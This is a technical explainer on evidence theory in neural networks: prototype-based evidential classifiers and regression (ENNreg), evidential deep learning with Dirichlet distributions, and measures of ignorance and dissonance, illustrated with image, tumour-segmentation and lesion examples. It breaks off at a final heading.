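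Deep networks are often confident when they should not be. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine within each. If one scales an input up far enough, it enters an unbounded region and stays there. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate, so the score with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients within a region, which they expect to hold for any normally trained network. By the bound above, the gap then goes to zero.

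The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues also show that if a network's scores fade with distance from the training examples, its probabilities instead become nearly equal far from the data. Another remedy, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), is to add an extra class that dominates the original classes far from the data. In evidence theory, this enlarges the frame. Far from the data, the network would then assign strong belief to "none of these classes", and the gap between belief and plausibility would still be narrow.

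## How can a network base belief on distance from known examples?

The intervals behind a softmax output narrow as an input moves away from the training data. They widen if evidence comes from similarity to known examples and fades with distance. Denœux's 1995 classifier does this by treating an input's nearest training examples as pieces of evidence about its class. The evidential neural network, from 2000, replaces the examples with a limited number of prototypes. A prototype is a point in the input space that training adjusts like any other parameter, so it need not match a real example.

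### From distance to mass

Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, describe the network's calculation in three steps. The first turns the distance $d_i$ between the input and prototype $i$ into a degree of support:

$$s_i = \alpha_i \exp\left(-(\eta_i d_i)^2\right)$$

The parameter $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, is the most support that the prototype can give, and $\eta_i$ controls how quickly the support fades. Training sets both. The second step turns the support into a mass function,

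$$m_i(\{\theta_k\}) = u_{ik}\, s_i, \qquad m_i(\Theta) = 1 - s_i$$

where $u_{ik}$ is the degree to which the prototype belongs to class $k$. These degrees add up to 1 over the classes. The third step combines the mass functions of all the prototypes with Dempster's rule.

Take a single prototype with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$ that belongs entirely to the class "cat":

| Distance | Support for cat | m(Θ) | Interval for cat |
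|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | [0.90, 1] |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | [0.70, 1] |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | [0.33, 1] |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | [0.02, 1] |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | [0.0001, 1] |

With several prototypes, the ignorance mass is

$$m(\Theta) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}\prod_i (1-s_i)$$

where κ is the total mass that the rule discards. As an input moves away from every prototype, each $s_i$ goes to 0 and $m(\Theta)$ goes to 1. With mass only on single classes and Θ, every class has a gap of $m(\Theta)$.

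The combination step also separates some cases that a single probability would merge. Suppose that an input is at a distance of 0.5 from one or two prototypes with the same $\alpha$ and $\eta$ as before:

| Nearby prototypes | m(cat) | m(fox) | m(Θ) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cat prototypes | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One cat and one fox prototype | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| One prototype, half cat and half fox | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |

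The last two rows show two ways a trained network can represent a region where cats and foxes look alike. Both give even odds, but the gap is 0.18 in one and 0.30 in the other, and only one has any conflict. The network's representation depends on where training happened to place the prototypes.

The rule's assumption of independent sources is doubtful here too, since training fits all the prototypes to the same examples. Ten cat prototypes that each give a support of only 0.1 produce a combined belief of 0.65, and twenty produce 0.88. The ignorance mass therefore depends partly on how many prototypes the designer chooses. It also depends on $\eta$, which sets how quickly support fades with distance. A prototype with $\eta = 0.1$ still gives a support of 0.82 at a distance of 3. Training adjusts $\eta$ to fit the labelled examples, but those examples do not show how quickly support should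 fade beyond them.

### On top of a deep network

Distances between raw photographs measure similarity poorly, because moving an animal slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values. Tong and colleagues therefore measure distances between features. In their classifier, the convolutional layers of an image network turn the photograph into a feature vector, and the prototype layer replaces softmax. A final layer uses the masses to choose a class, or a set of classes if the evidence is too weak to choose one.

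The whole network trains at once, so the features and the prototypes adapt to each other. The loss gives each class a score made up of its belief and a fixed share of the ignorance mass,

$$E_k = m(\{\theta_k\}) + (1-\nu)\, m(\Theta)$$

where $\nu$, between 0 and 1, expresses how pessimistic the decision-maker is. The loss is a form of cross-entropy, which is lowest when the score is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This requires all the mass to be on the correct class and none on Θ. If a network with ten classes and $\nu = 0.5$ put all its mass on Θ for a training image, its loss on that image would be 6.9, and with $\nu = 1$ it would be infinite. Admitting ignorance can still cost less than believing in a wrong class, but the loss never treats it as the ideal answer. The high ignorance mass on distant inputs comes from the exponential in the first step, which the designers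 built in.

Tong and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with three feature extractors. Replacing softmax barely changed the accuracy, which went from 89.6% to 89.8% with the weakest extractor, from 93.5% to 93.6% with the second, and from 99.2% to 99.1% with the strongest.

Tong and colleagues also tested the trained classifiers on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST, which has handwritten digits. They left out the CIFAR-100 classes that also appear in CIFAR-10. At intermediate levels of the user's tolerance for imprecise answers, the classifiers with prototypes rejected many of the unfamiliar images, by assigning them to the whole frame, but few of the familiar ones. The softmax classifiers could not do this. The classifiers with prototypes rejected more of the digits than of the unfamiliar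 photographs, which Tong and colleagues attribute to how little the digits resemble anything in CIFAR-10.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

The main weakness of this design is that the prototype layer receives only the features, so an unfamiliar photograph counts as distant only if the extractor gives it unfamiliar features.

If a classifier trained on cats, foxes and rabbits gets a photograph of a wolf, the wolf's features may land near a fox prototype. At a distance of 0.5, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the belief in "fox" is 0.70 and the ignorance mass is 0.30, the same as for a real fox at that distance. Training may make this more likely. The extractor lowers the loss by moving all fox photographs close to a fox prototype, and the loss does not reward it for preserving details that do not help to separate the three classes, which could include the details that distinguish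 a wolf from a fox. Machine-learning researchers often call this problem feature collapse.

The prototype layer does better than a softmax classifier on the scaled-up inputs that Hein and colleagues studied. Unless the features stop changing as the input is scaled up, their distance to every prototype grows without limit and $m(\Theta)$ goes to 1, whereas a softmax classifier would become certain. For photographs with ordinary pixel values, the result depends on what the extractor has learned.

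A better distance formula cannot fix the problem, because the features are already missing the information. The risk is probably greater when there are few features, since many kinds of input then have to fit into a small space.

### Outlining tumours

Medical image segmentation, which assigns a class to every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel), is one of the main uses of the prototype layer. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023; published in *Information Fusion*, 2025) applies the layer to scans of 173 patients with lymphoma. Each patient had a PET scan, which shows metabolic activity, and a CT scan, which shows anatomy. Experts outlined the tumours by hand. Huang and colleagues trained on 138 patients, tuned on 17 and tested on 18, and repeated this five times with different patients in the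 test set.

Each type of scan has its own U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, which reduces every voxel to two features. Ten prototypes then turn the features into masses on "lymphoma", "background" and Θ. Before combining the two scans, the network discounts each one according to its reliability. The simplest form of discounting multiplies all the masses by a reliability β and adds the remaining $1-\beta$ to Θ.

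Huang and colleagues use a version with a separate reliability for each class, which they illustrate with a cardiologist who assigns mass 0.7 to a heart disease, 0.2 to a lung disease and 0.1 to Θ. The cardiologist is fully reliable if the patient has the heart disease, but only 60% reliable if it is the lung disease. The plausibility of class $k$ becomes

$$1 - \beta_k + \beta_k\, \mathrm{Pl}(\{\theta_k\})$$

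so the plausibility of the heart disease stays at 0.8, while that of the lung disease rises from 0.3 to 0.58. The belief in the heart disease falls from 0.7 to 0.42, because the cardiologist might have missed the lung disease. The gap for both diseases widens from 0.1 to 0.38.

After discounting, the network multiplies the plausibilities from the two scans and rescales them to sum to 1. Training also sets the reliabilities. The results on the test patients were:

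| Model | Dice score | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with softmax | 0.770 | 0.056 | 0.310 |
| Average of five U-Nets | 0.802 | 0.063 | 0.343 |
| U-Net with prototype layer | 0.805 | 0.050 | 0.191 |
| One network per scan type, discounted and combined | 0.811 | 0.045 | 0.180 |

The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted tumour and the experts' outline, and 1 is a perfect match. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the prototype layer improved this measure most. The layer's Dice score was almost the same as five averaged U-Nets achieved, and the further gain from separate networks was not statistically significant.

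An earlier study by the same group, also on 173 patients, found a larger benefit. Denœux (2026), in *Evidential Machine Learning*, gives its Dice scores as 0.753 for a U-Net and 0.846 with the prototype layer, an advantage of 0.09, compared with 0.035 in the later study.

The second experiment in the 2025 study used 1,251 brain-tumour cases, each with four types of MRI scan. With nnFormer, a strong feature extractor, the average Dice score was 0.877 with softmax, 0.878 with the prototype layer, and 0.893 with separate networks and discounting. Most of the gain therefore came from how the system combined the scans. For the hardest region, the dead or non-enhancing core of the tumour, the full system raised the score from 0.740 to 0.805.

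The reliabilities learned from the lymphoma scans were above 0.99 for PET on both classes. For CT they were 0.86 on background and 0.98 on lymphoma. Huang and colleagues find this consistent with medical knowledge, since PET identifies active tumours and CT supplements it. But a network that used CT alone had a Dice score of 0.54, against 0.78 for PET alone, so a reliability of 0.98 does not mean the source is accurate by itself.

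These results support using the prototype layer to get better probabilities, but they don't test its ignorance mass. Huang and colleagues computed the calibration measures from the rescaled plausibilities, which leave out the width of the interval. The test patients also came from the same collection as the training patients. With two features per voxel, a type of tissue the network had never seen could easily have features close to a prototype's.

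*Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction* (2025) uses the same layer outside imaging, to predict intensive-care patients' outcomes from their health records and written notes.

### Belief about a number

Predicting a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, is harder for evidence theory because the frame, or set of possible answers, is infinite. One early method divided the range into bins, which made the predictions less accurate. *Quantifying Prediction Uncertainty in Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets* (Denœux, 2023) instead lets evidence support different values to different degrees.

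The starting point is a fuzzy set, which gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. "About 20 degrees" might have a membership of 1 at 20 degrees, slightly less at 21 and almost none at 30. A Gaussian fuzzy number has a bell-shaped membership function with centre $M$ and precision $h$:

$$\varphi(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{h}{2}(x-M)^2\right)$$

If the centre $M$ itself follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is a Gaussian random fuzzy number. Its three parameters are the most plausible value $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$, which represents chance, and the precision $h$, which measures how specific the evidence is.

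To find the belief and plausibility of a statement such as "between 18 and 22 degrees", one first holds $M$ fixed. The statement is possible to the highest degree of membership of any value inside the range, and necessary to the degree 1 minus the highest membership of any value outside it. Plausibility is the average possibility over all values of $M$, and belief is the average necessity. *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* (2026) gives both averages in closed form. For a prediction of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, they work out as follows:

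| Precision h | Belief in 18–22 degrees | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| infinite | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When $h = 0$, every value is fully possible, so the prediction carries no information, even though it still has a mean and a variance. When $h$ is infinite, the fuzzy number shrinks to a single point and the prediction becomes an ordinary normal distribution.

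The precision $h$ depends on the unit of measurement. For example, $h = 1$ in degrees Celsius becomes about 0.31 in degrees Fahrenheit. Precisions from different tasks are therefore not comparable, and it is risky to treat any particular value as high. *Permittivity Measurement in Multi-Phase Heterogeneous Concrete Using Evidential Regression Deep Network*, which applies the method to an electrical property of concrete, describes a prediction with low uncertainty as one with $h$ close to 1, but in a simulated example from Denœux, the precision is in the hundreds.

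### The ENNreg network

Denœux's network, called ENNreg, outputs the three parameters. Each prototype $k$ has a similarity $s_k$ to the input that fades with distance, as in the classifier. It also has its own linear formula $\mu_k(x)$ for predicting the answer near it, a variance $\sigma_k^2$ and a precision $h_k$. The network multiplies the precision by the similarity, so the evidence from a distant prototype becomes vague. It then combines all the prototypes with a generalisation of Dempster's rule:

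$$h = \sum_k s_k h_k, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_k s_k h_k \mu_k}{h}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_k s_k^2 h_k^2 \sigma_k^2}{h^2}$$

$h$ goes to 0 as an input moves far from every prototype. The network still outputs a value for $\mu$ and a variance that may look normal, so someone who reads only those two outputs would not notice that the input is far from the prototypes.

These formulas don't account for disagreement between prototypes. Suppose that two prototypes, each with a variance of 1 and a precision of 2 after the adjustment for similarity, both predict 20 degrees. The combined prediction is 20 with a variance of 0.5 and a precision of 4, which gives a belief of 0.92 that the temperature is between 18 and 22. If one prototype predicts 15 degrees and the other 25, the combined prediction, variance, precision and belief are all the same. Training discourages such disagreement near the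 training examples, but not in the gaps between them or beyond them.

This happens because of how the rule removes conflict. Two bell-shaped membership functions always overlap at least a little, so they never completely contradict each other under the rule. An earlier version of the rule gives less weight to pairs of centres that fit together badly. Denœux dropped it from ENNreg because the new version makes the calculations much simpler. *Evidential time-to-event prediction with calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2024), which extends the approach to predicting when an event such as death will occur, returns to the earlier version.

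### What the loss rewards

Measurements have limited precision, so Denœux treats an observed value $y$ as a narrow interval $[y]_\epsilon$ from $y-\epsilon$ to $y+\epsilon$. The loss for one example is

$$-\lambda \ln \mathrm{Bel}([y]_\epsilon) - (1-\lambda)\ln \mathrm{Pl}([y]_\epsilon)$$

Neither term would work alone. If the loss used only belief, an infinite $h$ would always be best, and expressing ignorance would never lower the loss. If it used only plausibility, $h = 0$ would give the lowest possible loss on every example, since every value would be fully plausible. With a mixture of the two, the best precision for a fixed error and variance is intermediate, and it falls as the error grows. The precision also depends on $\lambda$, which the designer chooses. Denœux sets it to 0.9, and a smaller value leads to more cautious predictions.

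The precision $h$ also depends on the size of the errors, whatever their cause. In the simulated example, Denœux drew 300 training points evenly from a range of inputs and made the noise increase from one end to the other. As the errors grew, the precision first rose and then fell. Since the points were spread evenly, a shortage of nearby data does not explain the fall. The precision responded to noise, which the variance was supposed to represent.

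Two further terms in the loss keep the network simple. One penalises high precisions and can switch off prototypes that the network doesn't need. The other penalises similarity that fades quickly with distance, which pushes the network towards a single linear formula. If similarity didn't fade at all, it would be 1 at every distance and $h$ would be the same for all inputs. Denœux chooses the strength of both penalties by how well the network predicts held-out data, so training on data with a nearly linear pattern could produce a network that gives little warning far from its examples.

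### Belief intervals and their coverage

A belief prediction interval at level $\alpha$ is the range around $\mu$ that has a belief of exactly $\alpha$. *DPsurv* (2025), a system that predicts cancer patients' survival from microscope slides, contrasts it with the ordinary prediction interval, which uses only the variance. In the temperature example with $h = 1$, the belief prediction interval at level 0.52 extends 2 degrees on either side of $\mu$, while the ordinary interval extends only 0.7 degrees.

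Denœux calls the predictions calibrated if, at every level $\alpha$, the belief intervals contain the true value at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. A network with a precision near 0 would meet this requirement with enormous intervals, so the coverage should also be close to $\alpha$ for the intervals to be useful.

Denœux tested ENNreg on ten public data sets with between 308 and 8,192 examples, training on 90% of each and testing on the rest, with 20 random splits. It was among the most accurate of nine methods on seven of the ten. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did better on two of the others. In predicting the strength of concrete, for example, their error was 4.64 and ENNreg's was 5.10. On six of the data sets, Denœux also compared ENNreg with published results from four neural methods for estimating uncertainty. ENNreg was about as accurate or better on all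 six, and among the best on four by negative log-likelihood. This comparison uses only $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, so it doesn't show whether $h$ is useful.

The coverage results do involve $h$, and they are mixed. On the Boston house price and building energy data, the belief intervals were calibrated but too wide because the precisions were too low, so Denœux doubled every precision. On the concrete data, the precisions were far too high and the intervals contained the true value too rarely, so Denœux had to divide the precisions by ten. On the wine data, the ordinary prediction intervals were already conservative, so $h$ was unnecessary. A single correction factor can fix the average coverage on a data set, but it leaves the ratio between the precisions of any two inputs unchanged. It therefore cannot help if the network gives an unfamiliar input too high a precision relative to familiar ones.

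### Later work

Several systems apply random fuzzy numbers to survival times, usually by predicting the logarithm of the time, which can be any real number. *EsurvFusion* (2024) trains a separate ENNreg module for each type of patient data, discounts each module by a learned reliability and then combines them. A source with a precision of 0 leaves the combined prediction unchanged, so the combination rule also suits patients with missing data, the case addressed by *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities*.

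A method Denœux published in 2025 makes a more fundamental change to where the precision comes from. It drops the prototypes and uses one network for the mean and another for the standard deviation. After training, it computes the relative likelihood of every other setting of the networks' weights, as in the belief function for logistic regression, and treats it as that setting's degree of possibility. The precision for an input then depends on how much the prediction varies among the settings that fit the data nearly as well as the trained one. For the average of $n$ readings with a known variance $\sigma^2$, the precision is $n/\sigma^2$, so it increases with the number of readings.

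Denœux considers the newer approach often easier to justify statistically, while prototypes are often easier to visualise and suit flexible local models and deep features. The two also define ignorance differently. ENNreg always assigns low precision to an input far from every prototype, whereas the newer method does so only if the settings that fit the data well give different predictions for it.

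## How does evidential deep learning produce an interval?

Unlike a prototype network, which gets its evidence from distances, evidential deep learning uses an ordinary network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class. A short formula converts these amounts into masses. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. It needs only one network and one pass per input.

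### From evidence to masses

Only the last step of the classifier changes. Sensoy and colleagues replace softmax with a function that never outputs negative numbers, such as ReLU, and interpret the output for class $k$ as its evidence $e_k$. With $K$ classes, the masses are

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k + K, \qquad m(\{\theta_k\}) = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad m(\Theta) = u = \frac{K}{S}$$

They add up to 1, and all of the mass is on single classes and Θ. The belief in a class is therefore its own mass, and its plausibility is that mass plus the ignorance mass $u$, which gives the interval

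$$\left[\frac{e_k}{S},\; \frac{e_k+K}{S}\right]$$

For a classifier of cats, foxes and rabbits, $K$ is 3:

| Evidence (cat, fox, rabbit) | u | Interval for cat | Interval for fox | Interval for rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.50 | [0.33, 0.83] | [0.17, 0.67] | [0, 0.50] |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.09 | [0.61, 0.70] | [0.30, 0.39] | [0, 0.09] |
| 200, 100, 0 | 0.01 | [0.66, 0.67] | [0.33, 0.34] | [0, 0.01] |

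The ratio between cat and fox is the same in the last three rows, and only the total amount of evidence narrows the intervals.

### The Dirichlet distribution

The same evidence also defines a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over all the possible vectors of class probabilities. Its parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, so $S$ is their sum, and its density at a vector $(p_1, \dots, p_K)$ is proportional to

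$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\,e_k}$$

Without evidence, every exponent is 0 and the density is flat, so all probability vectors are equally likely. With evidence of 20, 10 and 0, the density peaks where cat has a probability of 2/3 and fox 1/3. With evidence of 200, 100 and 0, the peak is in the same place but sharper.

The network's prediction is the mean of this distribution, $\hat p_k = (e_k+1)/S$. This equals the belief $e_k/S$ plus an equal share of the ignorance mass, so it is the pignistic probability. In Denœux's analysis, softmax outputs are rescaled plausibilities.

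The interval is not a range that probably contains the true class probability. With evidence of 200 and 100, the Dirichlet distribution gives the cat's probability a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.027, but the interval is only 0.01 wide. Under this distribution, the cat's probability has about a 15% chance of lying inside [0.66, 0.67]. As evidence accumulates, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to $1/S$, faster than the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$.

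### Opinions and marbles

Sensoy and colleagues took the conversion between masses and Dirichlet distributions from subjective logic, a calculus that Audun Jøsang set out in works such as *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. An "opinion" in subjective logic gives each answer $k$ a belief mass $b_k$ and a base rate $a_k$, which is the answer's probability in the absence of evidence. It also includes an ignorance mass $u$, called vacuity. The formula $b_k + a_k u$ converts the opinion into a single probability for each answer. Evidential networks normally use equal base rates of $1/K$ for $K$ answers. Suppose 5% of the lesions at a clinic are malignant, and a photograph is too blurred to provide any evidence. With a base rate of 0.05, the probability of malignancy would be 0.05 instead of 0.5, but the interval would still be [0, 1].

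Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, arrives at the same kind of interval by counting. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, presents Walley's example of a closed bag of marbles from which someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The question is how probable red is on a future draw. A Bayesian would choose one Dirichlet distribution to represent the state of knowledge before the first draw. Walley instead uses all the Dirichlet distributions with the same total weight $s$ and reports the lowest and highest answers. If $N_k$ of $n$ draws had colour $k$, these are

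$$\frac{N_k}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N_k+s}{n+s}$$

When one of six draws is red, Lee's *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* gives red the interval [0.125, 0.375] for $s=2$ and [0.143, 0.286] for $s=1$. Denœux's *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions* (2006) notes that the lower bounds form a belief function, with mass $N_k/(n+s)$ on each colour and $s/(n+s)$ on the whole frame. Setting $s = K$ and replacing the counts with evidence gives the masses of an evidential network.

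Walley would probably have objected to $s = K$. Nobody knows which colours the bag contains before it is opened, so he required that inferences should not depend on how one lists the possible outcomes. With $s = K$, one red marble in six gives [0.11, 0.44] if the list has three colours and [0.06, 0.69] if it has ten. If a network with 1,000 classes finds 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the ignorance mass is still 0.91. An ignorance mass of 0.3 therefore represents different amounts of evidence in networks with different numbers of classes. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022) note in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* that a flat starting distribution requires a weight of $K$, but that this weight overwhelms new evidence when there are many possible outcomes. They propose a weight that changes as evidence comes in.

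A more basic difference is that Walley's $N_k$ count the marbles someone has drawn from the bag, whereas no step in the network's calculation counts anything. A training set usually contains each photograph once, with one label. An evidence of 40 is comparable to 40 observations only if training makes the two correspond.

### What the training loss rewards

Sensoy and colleagues train with an expected squared error. For class probabilities drawn at random from the Dirichlet distribution, this is the average squared distance to the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $y_k$ for the label, it works out as

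$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The first term of the loss is the error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the distribution, which falls as evidence grows. Two other losses, based on cross-entropy, produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

Squared error alone does not stop a network from assigning evidence to wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. Some handwritten sixes contain the same circle, but if there are few of them, weakening the link between circles and zeros would cost more on the zeros than it would save on the sixes. They therefore add a penalty, which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

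$$\lambda_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

Here $\tilde\alpha$ is the list of Dirichlet parameters with the correct class reset to 1, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. The penalty's weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could make the network output no evidence before it has learned anything.

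For a photograph of a cat, the loss looks like this:

| Evidence (cat, fox, rabbit) | u | Expected squared error | Penalty at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 9, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0, 9, 0 | 0.25 | 1.56 | 2.29 |

The training loss is much lower when the network gives no evidence than when it gives evidence for the wrong class. For a photograph with a clear label, the loss is lowest when the evidence for the correct class is unlimited, so the ignorance mass on such photographs depends on when training stops and how large the network's outputs can get.

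The penalty has a stranger effect where classes overlap. Consider the type of lesion that is malignant in half of the cases, in a network with only the two classes "malignant" and "benign". By symmetry, the best output has the same evidence $e$ for both. Each example then costs

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(2e+3)} + \lambda\left(\ln(1+e) - \frac{e}{1+e}\right)$$

Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as $e$ grows, so the interval would narrow toward 0.5, as it should for well-documented even odds. With the full penalty, the loss is lowest at an evidence of about 0.12 for each class, giving an ignorance mass of 0.89 and an interval of [0.05, 0.95]. Each record of this type adds the same expression to the total loss, so the interval with the lowest loss is equally wide for ten records and for ten thousand. A lesion with well-documented even odds would therefore get almost the same interval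 as a blurred photograph.

The designer chooses the weight of the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (2026) uses the same type of loss with a weight of 0.1. In the lesion example, that weight would change the best evidence to about 1.8 per class and the interval to [0.32, 0.68].

### Unfamiliar inputs

The loss has no term for inputs outside the training set, so whether an unfamiliar photograph gets little evidence depends on how the network happens to generalise. Suppose someone scales an input up until every score changes at a constant rate, as in the theorem by Hein and colleagues. If any score is rising, its evidence grows without limit and $u$ goes to 0. If all are falling, ReLU eventually turns them into zeros and $u$ is 1. This is better than softmax, which becomes certain in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee a high $u$ on unfamiliar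 inputs.

Sensoy and colleagues first demonstrated their method by rotating an image of the digit 1. The softmax network confidently classified it as a 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees. The evidential network was about as accurate as softmax on ordinary digits (99.3% against 99.4%) and more accurate on five classes of CIFAR-10 (83% against 76%). However, Sensoy and colleagues compared methods on unfamiliar images using the entropy of the predicted probabilities, so those comparisons did not test $u$.

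Other researchers train the ignorance mass directly. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020) train a second network to generate unfamiliar images and add a loss term that rewards a high $u$ on them. In *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) classify the nodes of a graph, such as a set of linked documents. They give each node a target amount of evidence that decreases with its distance from the labelled nodes, the same idea as in prototype methods.

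### One width for every class

Since the gap for every class is $u$, the three intervals in each row of the first table are equally wide. Every class has a plausibility of at least $u$, so the network can rule out a class only by reducing $u$, which narrows all the intervals.

Suppose a photograph clearly shows a cat or a fox but certainly not a rabbit. To bring the rabbit's plausibility down to 0.05, the total evidence for cat and fox has to be at least 57. If it is split evenly, both get an interval of [0.475, 0.525], as if the photograph had shown that the odds really were even. If the mass stays on Θ instead, the rabbit is as plausible as the cat. Neither output represents a photograph that rules out the rabbit but doesn't help choose between cat and fox. An evidential network has no evidence against a class. In Denœux's reading, a softmax layer does, and this evidence gives it mass on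 sets of classes.

*Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) uses the term vagueness for evidence that supports a set of answers without distinguishing between them. For example, a colour-blind person may see that a ball is "red or green, but certainly not black or white". Opinions with mass only on single answers and the whole frame never contain vagueness, but the paper defines a larger class, "hyper-opinions", that can. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) extends the training method of evidential deep learning to sets of classes.

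### Missing and conflicting evidence

The ignorance mass measures only how much evidence there is. To measure how evenly the evidence is split, Jøsang and colleagues define dissonance. For two classes with belief masses $b_i$ and $b_j$, the balance is 1 if they are equal and 0 if one of them is 0:

$$\mathrm{Bal}(i,j) = 1-\frac{|b_i-b_j|}{b_i+b_j}$$

Dissonance takes each class's average balance with its rivals, weighted by the rivals' beliefs, and multiplies it by the class's own belief:

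$$\mathrm{diss} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} b_i\, \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j\, \mathrm{Bal}(i,j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j}$$

If only two classes have any evidence, this is twice the smaller belief. If only one class has evidence, the formula divides by zero, but the value tends to 0 as the other classes' evidence shrinks, so it is sensible to set it to 0. Zhao and colleagues also set it to 0 when there is no evidence.

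Hu and colleagues illustrate the two scores with three sets of Dirichlet parameters for a problem with three classes:

| Dirichlet parameters | Evidence | Mean probability of class 1 | Interval for class 1 | u | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 1, 1 | 49, 0, 0 | 0.96 | [0.94, 1] | 0.06 | 0 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 49, 49, 49 | 0.33 | [0.33, 0.35] | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 |

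The last two rows have the same mean probabilities, so no score computed from those probabilities, including entropy, can distinguish plentiful but evenly split evidence from no evidence. The ignorance mass and dissonance distinguish the two cases easily, and they have become the usual way to tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence in these networks.

The dissonance formula has to use the belief masses. The smoke classifier instead uses the Dirichlet parameters and mean probabilities, which gives parameters (1, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 50) the same score, 0.67.

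Zhao and colleagues prove that the ignorance mass $u$ and dissonance never add up to more than 1, because dissonance can't exceed the total belief, $1-u$. Evidence of 1 for cat and 1 for fox gives an ignorance mass of 0.6 and a dissonance of 0.4, and evidence of 10 for each gives 0.13 and 0.87. A low dissonance can therefore mean that the evidence mostly supports one class or that there is too little evidence for dissonance to be high.

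Dissonance does not distinguish conflicting evidence from chance. If a lesion's colour points strongly to malignant and its border to benign, the network might output 49 units of evidence for each class, but it might do the same for a lesion with well-known even odds. An evidential network outputs only a total per class, so there are no separate sources from which to compute κ. Researchers therefore disagree about whether dissonance is aleatoric or epistemic. The smoke classifier's designers label it aleatoric, but *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) classifies discord, for which it lists dissonance as a synonym, as epistemic. Jøsang and colleagues name causes of both sorts, including broken sensors, deliberate deception and situations that really do change over time.

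The ignorance mass can also mean something different when a network has several evidence outputs, or heads. In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), each type of data has its own head, and a head whose data are missing has an ignorance mass near 1. In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026), Yager's rule adds the conflict between heads to the ignorance mass, so a high value may mean that the heads disagree.

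### Mapping the two scores onto an image

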